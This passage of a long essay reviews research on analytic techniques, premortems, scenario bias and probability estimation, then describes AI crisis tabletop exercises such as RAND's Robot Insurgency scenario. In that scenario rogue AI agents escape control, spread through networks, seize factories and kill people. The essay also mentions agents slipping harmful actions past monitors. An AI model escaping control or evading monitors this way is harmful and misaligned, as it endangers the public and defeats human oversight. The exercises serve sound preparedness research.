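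Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared British analysts who used the method with others who didn't, on a task of the same type. The participants were apparently the same group of people, so the two papers should probably count as one experiment. The analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate than the others. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and combined the answers of different analysts. For example, if someone gives four exclusive and exhaustive possibilities 40%, 30%, 30% and 20%, the total is 120%, and scaling the numbers down gives 33%, 25%, 25% and 17%. The two corrections together reduced the average error by 61%.

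Martha Whitesmith, a British researcher, tested whether the method protects people from confirmation bias and from giving undue weight to evidence because of the order in which it arrives. In results published in 2019, she found that it did not significantly reduce the share of participants who made either error.

So analysis of competing hypotheses looks like a poor way to find the most probable answer to a well-defined question. That finding has limited bearing on imagination, because in the British experiment the researchers supplied the hypotheses and the analysts only had to judge between them. The FAA's analysts already had a suicide hijacking on their list, but the developer's staff in the example would first have to think of untraced harm. In these studies, no researchers measured whether drawing up the matrix leads people to add a possibility they would otherwise have missed.

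Advocates of the premortem usually cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that it had shown a 30% increase in people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes. The study does not support the word "correctly", because the researchers did not check whether people's explanations turned out to be true. They asked people to explain events, varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or uncertain, and examined the explanations people gave.

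People who treated an event as certain gave longer explanations, with more reasons in the form of specific episodes, while setting the event in the past made little difference. This suggests that the leader of a premortem should say firmly that the plan has failed, and need not worry much about the imaginary date. Detailed reasons help a group look for weak points, but they can still be wrong.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly in 2010. They had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and the premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other forms of criticism did, including listing pros and cons. Lower confidence was an improvement if the plan was worse than people had thought. Some evidence also supports the silent writing at the start of a premortem. Coulthart found that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity,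 and other research shows that groups brainstorming aloud produce fewer and worse ideas.

### Noise and opposite biases

In the best-known critique of the techniques, published in 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Philip Tetlock questioned whether lower confidence is an improvement. They argued that biases come in opposite pairs. Analysts can be overconfident or underconfident, and can cling to an old view or overreact to the latest report. The inventors of the techniques mostly worried about one bias in each pair, so an agency that uses the techniques cannot tell when it has pushed its analysts too far toward the other.

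Training or techniques meant to reduce overconfidence can make forecasts worse when analysts are already underconfident. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and a later study of more than 2,000 Canadian forecasts found the same. Suppose that events to which analysts give an 80% chance actually happen 90% of the time. Their average Brier score on those events is 0.10. If a technique makes them more cautious and they say 70%, the score worsens to 0.13. If they had said 90%, it would have been 0.09. A statistician could have improved these forecasts by moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

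Chang and his colleagues also thought the techniques did not account for noise, meaning random variation in how people judge the same material. (Wohlstetter used the word for irrelevant signs.) Each small judgement adds some variation of its own, even though breaking a problem down this way looks objective. The AI matrix has twenty cells. If two analysts had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each one, they would produce identical matrices only about 12% of the time. The analysts might still rank the hypotheses in the same order, and errors in different cells can cancel out. Chang and his colleagues had good reasons to suspect that the techniques make noise worse on balance, but they did not show it, and they pointed out that nobody had checked.

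Practitioners defend the techniques on several grounds. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote the standard handbook, argued that a technique has "face validity" if it addresses a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to work. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the techniques make analysts articulate their reasoning and examine other explanations. But a technique can address a real flaw and still fail or have side effects, and experiments are needed to test whether one that appears to work actually does.

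Others object that the experiments test individuals on artificial puzzles, whereas the techniques are meant for groups of experts working on real problems. This objection is fair, and it gives the agencies a reason to run better experiments. Artner and colleagues also see the purpose of intelligence differently. They compare the analyst to a football scout, whose job is to help the coach beat the other team, not to predict the score. On this view, a technique that leads analysts to consider a wider range of outcomes succeeds even if it doesn't improve anyone's probability estimates.

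I think the scout analogy works well for the premortem and what-if exercises, which produce a list of things to guard against. It works less well for analysis of competing hypotheses, which ends in a ranking. Even a scout needs to know which plays the other team uses often, since the coach can't train for all of them. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told a National Academies workshop that the agencies cannot judge new tools or training without a quantitative measure of accuracy.

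In The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, a practitioner accepts that the standards may be followed only for show, but argues that AI tools can now test competing hypotheses at scale. That would save a lot of time. An agency could also measure noise by having a model fill in the same matrix a hundred times and seeing how much the ranking of hypotheses changes. A stable ranking might still be wrong, because all hundred runs could share a mistake.

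### Joining the techniques to forecasts

The main alternative is crowdsourced forecasting, in which many people give probabilities for precise questions and organisers combine and score the answers. American agencies sponsored research on it from 2010 to 2020. *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the agencies struggled to incorporate the results into their reports.

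*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, RAND, May 2026) proposes using forecasting to complement the established techniques, not replace them. Analysts would go on planning scenarios and using red teams, as they were trained to, and forecasters would add carefully designed questions and explicit probabilities. The paper is a proposal, so it is not evidence that the combination works better than either part.

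RAND's forecasters have procedures for linking the two. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes how to break a broad issue into questions specific enough to forecast. The process comes from the company Cultivate Labs, which based it on the agencies' techniques. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint project with the forecasting platform Metaculus, experts and forecasters work through five steps and concentrate on the drivers that are both important and uncertain. One of their examples is the question of how AI will change now that companies have shipped agents as desktop products.

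The developer's staff could do the same with their list of assumptions. They might ask for the probability that an audit before July will find an agent holding a password it should not have, that testers will get a harmful action past the monitors, or that the company will run ten times as many agents by the end of the year. The answers would be known within months, so the staff could see during the year whether their assumptions were failing. They would also need a probability for serious harm itself, and someone outside the team to score the forecasts.

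## What imagining an event does to judgements of its likelihood

What-if analysis and the premortem both require people to suppose that something has already happened. This helps them think of details, but it can also change how likely they think the event is, even though they have learned nothing new. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did (Carroll, 1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*).

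Some of the students also had to explain the result they imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll therefore attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely when it comes easily to mind. In his second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted an invitation to a major post-season game, but their predictions of the team's win-loss record did not change.

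Thomas Schelling complained that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Carroll's students made the reverse mistake, judging an event more probable because it had become familiar after only minutes of imagining it. An analyst who works on one scenario for a month may be much more prone to this error.

### How detail makes a story convincing

A detailed story, like those in *Global Trends*, is unlikely to come true in full, but the right detail can make it feel more likely. In April 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students about the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, even though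 the first question already included floods caused by earthquakes.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy and found it among professionals too. They tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47%.

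One weakness of this comparison is that the two groups were different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the first group may have forgotten about Poland. If so, the scenario reminded the second group of a real way a crisis could start, and the first group's estimate was the worse one. Forgetting is a less plausible explanation in another of their experiments, in which the same people answered both questions. Respondents were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of the 147 respondents, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question.

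When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only about a quarter of respondents made the mistake. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies, a claim Collins examines at length in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. A quarter is still a lot of people, but the wording is easy to change.

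An example with invented numbers shows how to correct a judgement of how likely a detailed story is. Suppose a port's security planners imagine that a terrorist group has decided to bomb the port. The group recruits a dock worker, obtains explosives, avoids police attention, gets the bomb through the gate, and does enough damage to close the port for a week. The planners judge each of these five steps 80% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, even though the whole story seems probable because each step is.

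Even 33% is far too high for the yearly risk, because the story begins with a group that has already decided to attack. If the chance of a group deciding to attack is 2% a year, the chance of the whole story is about 0.7% a year. The planners would then need to add the chances of other routes to the same damage, such as an attack from the sea.

### Splitting a risk into parts

People also overestimate a risk when they consider its causes one at a time. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. The support for a description A, written s(A), is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If B is the alternative to A, the judged probability of A is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Splitting, or "unpacking", A into A1 and A2 reminds people of evidence they had overlooked, so s(A1)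 + s(A2) is usually larger than s(A), and the judged probability of A rises. Unpacking B lowers the judged probability of A.

In one of their studies, Stanford students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other students considered heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. But later work by Steven Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking a category into untypical examples can lower its judged probability. A far-fetched scenario may therefore make a real threat seem less likely.

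Suppose the port's planners now ask how likely it is that something will close the port for a week next year. Records from similar ports show 20 such closures in 200 years of operation, counting each port's years separately, so the risk is about 10%. The planners judge six causes in turn without looking at the records, and their estimates, again invented for this example, add up to 25%.

| Cause of a week's closure | First judgement | Corrected |
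|---|---|---|
| Storm | 6% | 1.9% |
| Strike | 5% | 1.6% |
| Cyberattack | 5% | 1.6% |
| Ship collision | 4% | 1.3% |
| Fire | 3% | 1.0% |
| Terrorist attack | 2% | 0.6% |
| Anything else | Not considered | 2.0% |
| Total | 25% | 10.0% |

The possibility of two closures in the same year explains little of the excess, because the chance of at least one closure is still about 23% if the six causes are independent. To correct the figures, the planners start from the 10%. They find that 4 of the 20 recorded closures had causes that weren't on their list, so they set aside 2 percentage points for "anything else". They then multiply each of their first judgements by 8/25, so that the six named causes add up to the remaining 8 points.

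The correction fixes the total but keeps the planners' judgement of how likely each cause is relative to the others. If they exaggerated terrorism more than storms because they had just written a story about a bomb, the table's figure for terrorism is still too high relative to storms. Counting how often each cause appears in the records would be better, though 20 closures are too few to give reliable estimates for the rare causes.

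Philip Tetlock found the same inflation among experts on politics. In an exercise described in his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked specialists around the time of Quebec's independence referendum whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities initially added up to 1, as they should. He then had them consider many sub-scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

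Tetlock had divided his experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything, and foxes, who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes generally forecast better, but they did worst in this exercise, where their totals averaged 2.09. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a summary for Econlib (2006), adds that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected, and that the exercise raised the probabilities assigned to events that did not happen.

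An expert who gave a high probability to Canada breaking up was not obviously foolish, since Quebec voted to stay by about one percentage point. But probabilities that total 209% are wrong whatever the voters did. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) reported something similar when experts considered how history might have gone differently. Imagining particular alternatives could surprise experts who thought the outcome had been inevitable, but experts who put more effort into alternative histories risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

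These results are a problem for making imagination routine. A red cell or a scenario project needs open-minded people, and in Tetlock's exercise they were the most prone to overestimate the likelihood of the scenarios they imagined.

### What people leave out

People also misjudge likelihood when they fail to imagine possible causes. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how people use a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree for a car that won't start had six branches for specific causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The 93 people who saw the full tree attributed an average of 7.8 of every 100 failures to "other". Another 29 people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They attributed 14 to "other", but would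 have attributed 46.8 if they had noticed what was missing.

The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience. Those who saw the shortened tree attributed 21.5 failures to "other", whereas the answers of those who saw the full tree implied 44.1. The researchers later wrote in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) that what was out of sight was effectively out of mind. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason.

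Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered two explanations besides availability. People may be unsure which problems belong to which branch, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Trust would be a sensible reason to give "other" a low figure in an experiment about cars, but a bad reason for officials reading a list of threats, because the people who wrote the list may have forgotten the same things as the officials.

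The same diagram can produce both errors. The original paper, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), also reported that a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two. Whoever draws the tree can therefore unintentionally make a cause seem more important by dividing it, or less important by leaving it out. Analysts following the 9/11 Commission's four steps will probably overestimate the threat from aircraft and underestimate the threat from trucks if they draw up detailed scenarios for aircraft and none for trucks.

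Multiplying probabilities can also hide a failure to consider how events are connected. Suppose a nuclear plant has five emergency cooling systems, each with a 10% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, however, the designers had not separated the safety systems' electrical cables, and a single fire in 1975 damaged all five systems. The calculation for the bomb at the port avoids this error only if the planners judge each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened. For example, a group clever enough to recruit a dock worker may also be better than average at escaping the police.

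### Scenarios that improved judgement

Most people are too sure of what they know, and considering other possibilities can reduce their overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues described experiments in which people gave a range they thought was 98% likely to contain the true value of some quantity. The true value fell outside the range in 20–50% of cases, rather than the expected 2%. In 1993 the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported that business students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. He thought scenarios might work by setting one bias against another, since a plausible story makes people take seriously an outcome they had ruled out through overconfidence.

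Wider ranges do not show whether someone's best estimate has become more accurate. The best test of accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that American intelligence sponsored. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. About 1,600 people took part in this comparison in the first year. The training lasted about 45 minutes, and the forecasters then spent months predicting events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy.

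Scenario training improved accuracy, though by less than probability training did. The researchers used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is again better. On forecasts made in a question's first week, people who worked alone scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Teams scored 0.42, 0.36 and 0.35 respectively. By the final week, teams with scenario training had lost their advantage and scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of untrained teams, while teams with probability training scored 0.19.

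This seems to contradict Tetlock's exercise, but the trainers had changed the method. They taught people to generate more possible futures, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 1. The experiment therefore supports combining imagination with such warnings, but it cannot show how much each contributed. Its questions were also open for only about 100 days on average, and nobody in the tournament was estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

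### Movie plots and one-per-cent chances

After September 11, American officials had good reason to fear that they were still overlooking threats. The security technologist Bruce Schneier thought they had begun to focus on the stories they found exciting and overlook the rest. In 2005 he coined the term "movie-plot threat" for a terrorist attack so specific and dramatic that it could come from a film, such as one in which terrorists spread anthrax from crop dusters. The next year he held a contest for the best plot, and his readers easily invented them.

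Schneier objected mainly that money spent defending against one plot is wasted if the terrorists choose another, whereas intelligence, investigation and emergency services help against many. Yet he considered reinforced cockpit doors, a response to a very specific plot, one of the few measures since 2001 that had made flying safer. The doors are worth having because they obstruct any attack that requires a passenger to reach the controls. A detailed scenario can lead to a good defence, provided that somebody checks what else the defence would stop.

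The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed the appeal of such plots to what he called probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, he argued, people react to how bad it is and hardly notice how likely it is. He cited an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, which is less frightening, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. Even the word "terrorism" can have this effect. In a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people would pay an average of $14.12 for flight insurance against death from terrorism, but $12.03 for insurance against death from any cause.

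Vice President Dick Cheney turned something like probability neglect into policy. According to Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". A 1% chance of a nuclear attack deserves a great deal of attention. If the attack would cost $1 trillion, a government could reasonably spend up to $10 billion to remove the risk, even without giving extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. Treating the attack as certain would justify spending up to $1 trillion, a hundred times as much.

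The doctrine also leaves out the dangers of the response. Sunstein pointed out that precautions create risks of their own, as the cockpit doors did. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The invasion of Iraq, which Suskind linked to the doctrine, did far more harm.

In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart put the increase in American homeland security spending at about $75 billion a year. They assumed that it reduced losses from terrorism by 45%, and that each attack would cost $100 million, roughly what a successful car bomb in Times Square might have done. For the extra spending to break even, there would have to be 75 billion / (0.45 × 100 million) = 1,667 such attacks a year without it, or more than four a day.

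But the answer depends heavily on the attack one imagines. By the same arithmetic, the spending breaks even if it is aimed at attacks that cost $200 billion each and would otherwise happen about five times in six years. For a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion, the break-even rate is once in thirty years. Mueller thought that terrorists were very unlikely to get a nuclear weapon. His conclusion relies on that judgement as much as on the arithmetic, though his method lets readers see which estimate they would have to dispute.

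### Lee Clarke's defence of worst cases

The sociologist Lee Clarke defended the thinking that Schneier and Sunstein distrusted. In *Worst Cases* (2006), he contrasted probabilistic thinking, which starts with how likely a disaster is, with "possibilistic thinking", which is about what would happen if it occurred. He argued that officials often use a low probability to end the discussion before anyone has considered the consequences. Knowing that a week-long power cut is unlikely, for instance, does not help a hospital's staff work out what they would do in one.

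Clarke was also right to doubt small probabilities for events with no track record. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published a large study of the risk of a reactor meltdown, with uncertainty ranges for its estimates. A review committee later said it was certain that the ranges were too narrow, but could not say by how much. Such figures may look more reliable than a story even when their assumptions are just as uncertain.

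He wanted to keep probability, but not as the only respectable way to think about disasters. This is sensible, but officials cannot choose which disasters to prepare for just by knowing that they are possible. An asteroid, a new virus and a bomb at the port are all possible, and money spent on one is not available for the others. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) answer the complaint that unique events have no probabilities by pointing out that every event is unique in some way, and that forecasts about unique events can still be made more accurate. However, their evidence comes from geopolitical questions, which are much easier to compare with past cases than a new kind of disaster is.

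Possibilistic thinking is most useful for preparations that work whatever causes the emergency, such as the hospital's generator, and much less useful for deciding whether to start a war or close an industry, where a wrong decision either way does serious harm.

### Keeping the story apart from the estimate

The simplest safeguard is to have one group write the scenarios and another estimate their likelihood. Before the writers start, the estimators judge how likely it is that something, whatever the cause, will close the port for a week. They then receive the facts and causes the writers have found, preferably without the prose, and estimate again. If their estimate rises, they have to name the new fact or cause that justifies the increase, such as a possible cause they had forgotten. Having read a gripping account of the explosion isn't a good reason. The experiments provide reasonable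 support for this division of labour, though none of them tested it.

Requiring probabilities to add up to 100% catches the most obvious errors but doesn't undo the effect of imagination. Tetlock found this when he had his experts adjust their inflated totals. The foxes did not return to their first answers, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Suppose someone thinks a treaty is equally likely to survive or collapse, then imagines the collapse in detail and raises its probability to 80%, leaving survival at 50%. Scaling the total back to 100% puts collapse at 62%, although the person has learned nothing new. So forecasters need to keep their first answers, and their list of outcomes needs a category for everything nobody has thought of.

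Estimators should also start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, before considering what is special about the present case. Slovic and colleagues wrote that around 1980 about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams. The builders of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976, had been absolutely certain that they had solved its problems. A base rate of 1 in 300 might have made their certainty harder to defend, though they could not have used it to identify what was wrong.

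An event that has never happened has no past frequency to estimate from, but its absence is still evidence. If a kind of disaster has not occurred in 30 years and conditions have stayed the same, a risk much above 10% a year is hard to believe, because at 10% the chance of 30 years without one would be only about 4%. Three years without one is much weaker evidence, since even at a risk of 50% a year that would happen one time in eight. Capable AI agents have been in wide use for about three years, and they keep changing, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence either way about the risk of loss of control. Anyone estimating that risk has to rely on broader comparisons, such as how often new technologies have caused large accidents, and give a wide range.

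Finally, somebody has to write the estimates down and score them. Many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and others said that they had nearly been right or that their mistake was the better one to make. A single forecast of 1% is hard to score, because the event will probably not happen whether the true chance is 1% or 5%, but a large number of such forecasts can be scored together. If an agency gives 1,000 separate warnings a 1% chance each and about 50 come true, its analysts are underestimating the danger; if none do, they are probably exaggerating it. Richard Clarke's hundreds of thousands of warnings would have been more than enough for this test.

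## Crisis exercises about advanced AI

Governments hold tabletop exercises to learn who would take charge of a disaster and with what powers, which they can't learn from an estimate of its likelihood. Participants play decision-makers and talk their way through an invented crisis, as Richard Clarke's guests did with the stolen Learjet in 1998. RAND has probably run more of these exercises about advanced AI than anyone else. Rich Girven, who works on its "Day After AGI" series, wrote in autumn 2025 that his team had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios in a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players each time. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

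Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers dispute the definition.

### How a Day After exercise works

The format predates concerns about AI. RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on computer networks in the 1990s, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, traces the format's name to a television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched in 1983.

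The designers write the whole crisis beforehand and divide it into two turns. Ten to sixteen players arrive without preparation. In the American sessions they usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser who has called the meeting. Each player represents a department's interests but does not have to imitate its head. An expert briefs them on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss their goals, consider options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn they get further news, usually bad, and repeat the steps. At the end they reconsider their first recommendation, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.

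Notetakers record the discussion. After several groups have played the same scenario, analysts compare the notes to identify the judgements the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they needed but could not find.

The story takes place only 12 to 18 months ahead, and unless the designers specify otherwise, the world is as it is today. Any gap the players run into is therefore probably a gap in the present government. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, explained that they chose the format because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, not through laws passed in advance. (The other reports in the series have the same main title.)

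### The Robot Insurgency

Starting in spring 2025, RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times in two months, with a different group each time. The players first learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies cannot tell who is responsible.

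A week later in the story, the agencies confirm that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

In every group, the response depended on whom the players blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. These responses conflict, since a government can hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

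The designers partly built this finding into the exercise by withholding the attacker's identity and inviting players to consider it. Almost any group would then have talked about attribution. A more informative result is that the players' preferred responses to the possible attackers were incompatible, which makes a wrong guess very dangerous. The players also identified measures they would take whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better defending military communications.

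Besides faster attribution, they wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system very quickly. They noted that most of the people who could do this are employed by private companies, and that the government would have to ask the owners of the affected networks what the agents were doing. They wanted infrastructure that could survive the attack, with backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group realised that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications too, so officials might be unable to coordinate any response.

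Above all, the players wanted a plan for finding infected machines, tracking them and shutting them down. All four groups doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn every group wanted to attack the agents, but nobody was sure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some players thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

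Smith and colleagues listed the players by background, and most were not people who would face such a crisis.

| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and 11 of the 17 officials played in the fourth run. In the other three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts imagining what officials would want. RAND had also picked the analysts for their familiarity with AI, which cabinet members may not share.

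Smith and colleagues reported that many points came up in all four runs. If only half of all possible groups would raise a particular point, four groups would still all raise it about 6% of the time. Agreement among four groups therefore suggests that a concern is common, but some of the agreement may come from the scenario or from the options that RAND supplied. The players also did not have to pay for anything on their list, so the list is weak evidence of what a government with a limited budget should buy first.

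### Other crises, other players

In another of RAND's scenarios, China announces a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months, and an American company then says it has crossed the threshold and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. If players' recommendations depend this heavily on their existing beliefs, whoever chooses the players has a large influence on the results.

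RAND has since recruited more players. In April 2026, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reported on ten runs with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts. In its Viral Uplift scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed over whether AI had merely made biological attacks easier or had changed the threat completely, and over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their first priority was better surveillance for disease outbreaks and earlier warning. These would also help against a natural virus, so they are worth having even if the scenario is far-fetched.

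The European sessions came closer to rehearsing a real cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes three of them, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France with fifteen to twenty senior officials each. RAND's European branch organised them with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. In the scenario, criminals carry out large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, an invented model whose developer the government has funded and publicly backed. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Officials can pressure FlowGPT's developer, but they have no comparable influence over a model that people run on their own machines.

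The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or an unusually bad week of cybercrime, because nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance. They also had no assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, and had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model might be. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong company. Having someone play the economics minister makes it hard to ignore this political difficulty, which a written plan could easily leave out.

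The US government has held exercises of its own. In June 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, brought more than 50 experts from governments and companies together for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA kept the simulated incident secret but said the exercise concerned current threats and how officials and companies could share information about them. The subject was much more modest than a robot insurgency, but it was part of CISA's existing job.

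### Games in which the players race to build the AI

Intelligence Rising is a game that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017. Its players usually cause the crisis, whereas players in a Day After exercise cannot prevent it. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words, and decides what AI research to pursue. It can keep its choices secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice. If a team deploys "radically transformative" AI, the game's most advanced kind, another roll determines whether it is safe.

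*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. The companies in the games nearly always raced each other when their research was public. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leading side. In a few, the players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one party secretly broke the agreement. Global stability, scored out of 10, typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

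Some of this comes from the rules. The designers wrote that they built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that companies outpaced governments in most games. Their most striking observation is that no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so ignorance of the risks is an unlikely explanation. But players risk only losing a game, whereas a real chief executive would have more to lose and far more to gain. After several hours, most people also want to see how the game ends.

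The paper also relies on the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game and ran all 43 sessions, as they openly acknowledged. They had filled in record forms for only 17 games. They reported that players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and said they themselves had become more accepting of China winning the race. But nearly all the in-person games took place in Britain, the United States and other Western countries. The games are therefore useful evidence of how such players imagine China, but provide little evidence about the Chinese government itself.

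The game's designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates to challenge players' assumptions. Real progress then turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their estimates. They had imagined faster progress as a teaching tool but hadn't taken it fully seriously as a forecast, which is roughly the mistake the 9/11 Commission described.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has turned the scenario into a game. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and AI improved at the pace set by the scenario, whether or not the players agreed with that forecast. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the invitation to a Montreal session, describes a later version that begins in January 2028, when an American company has just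 built an AI that can work as a remote employee.

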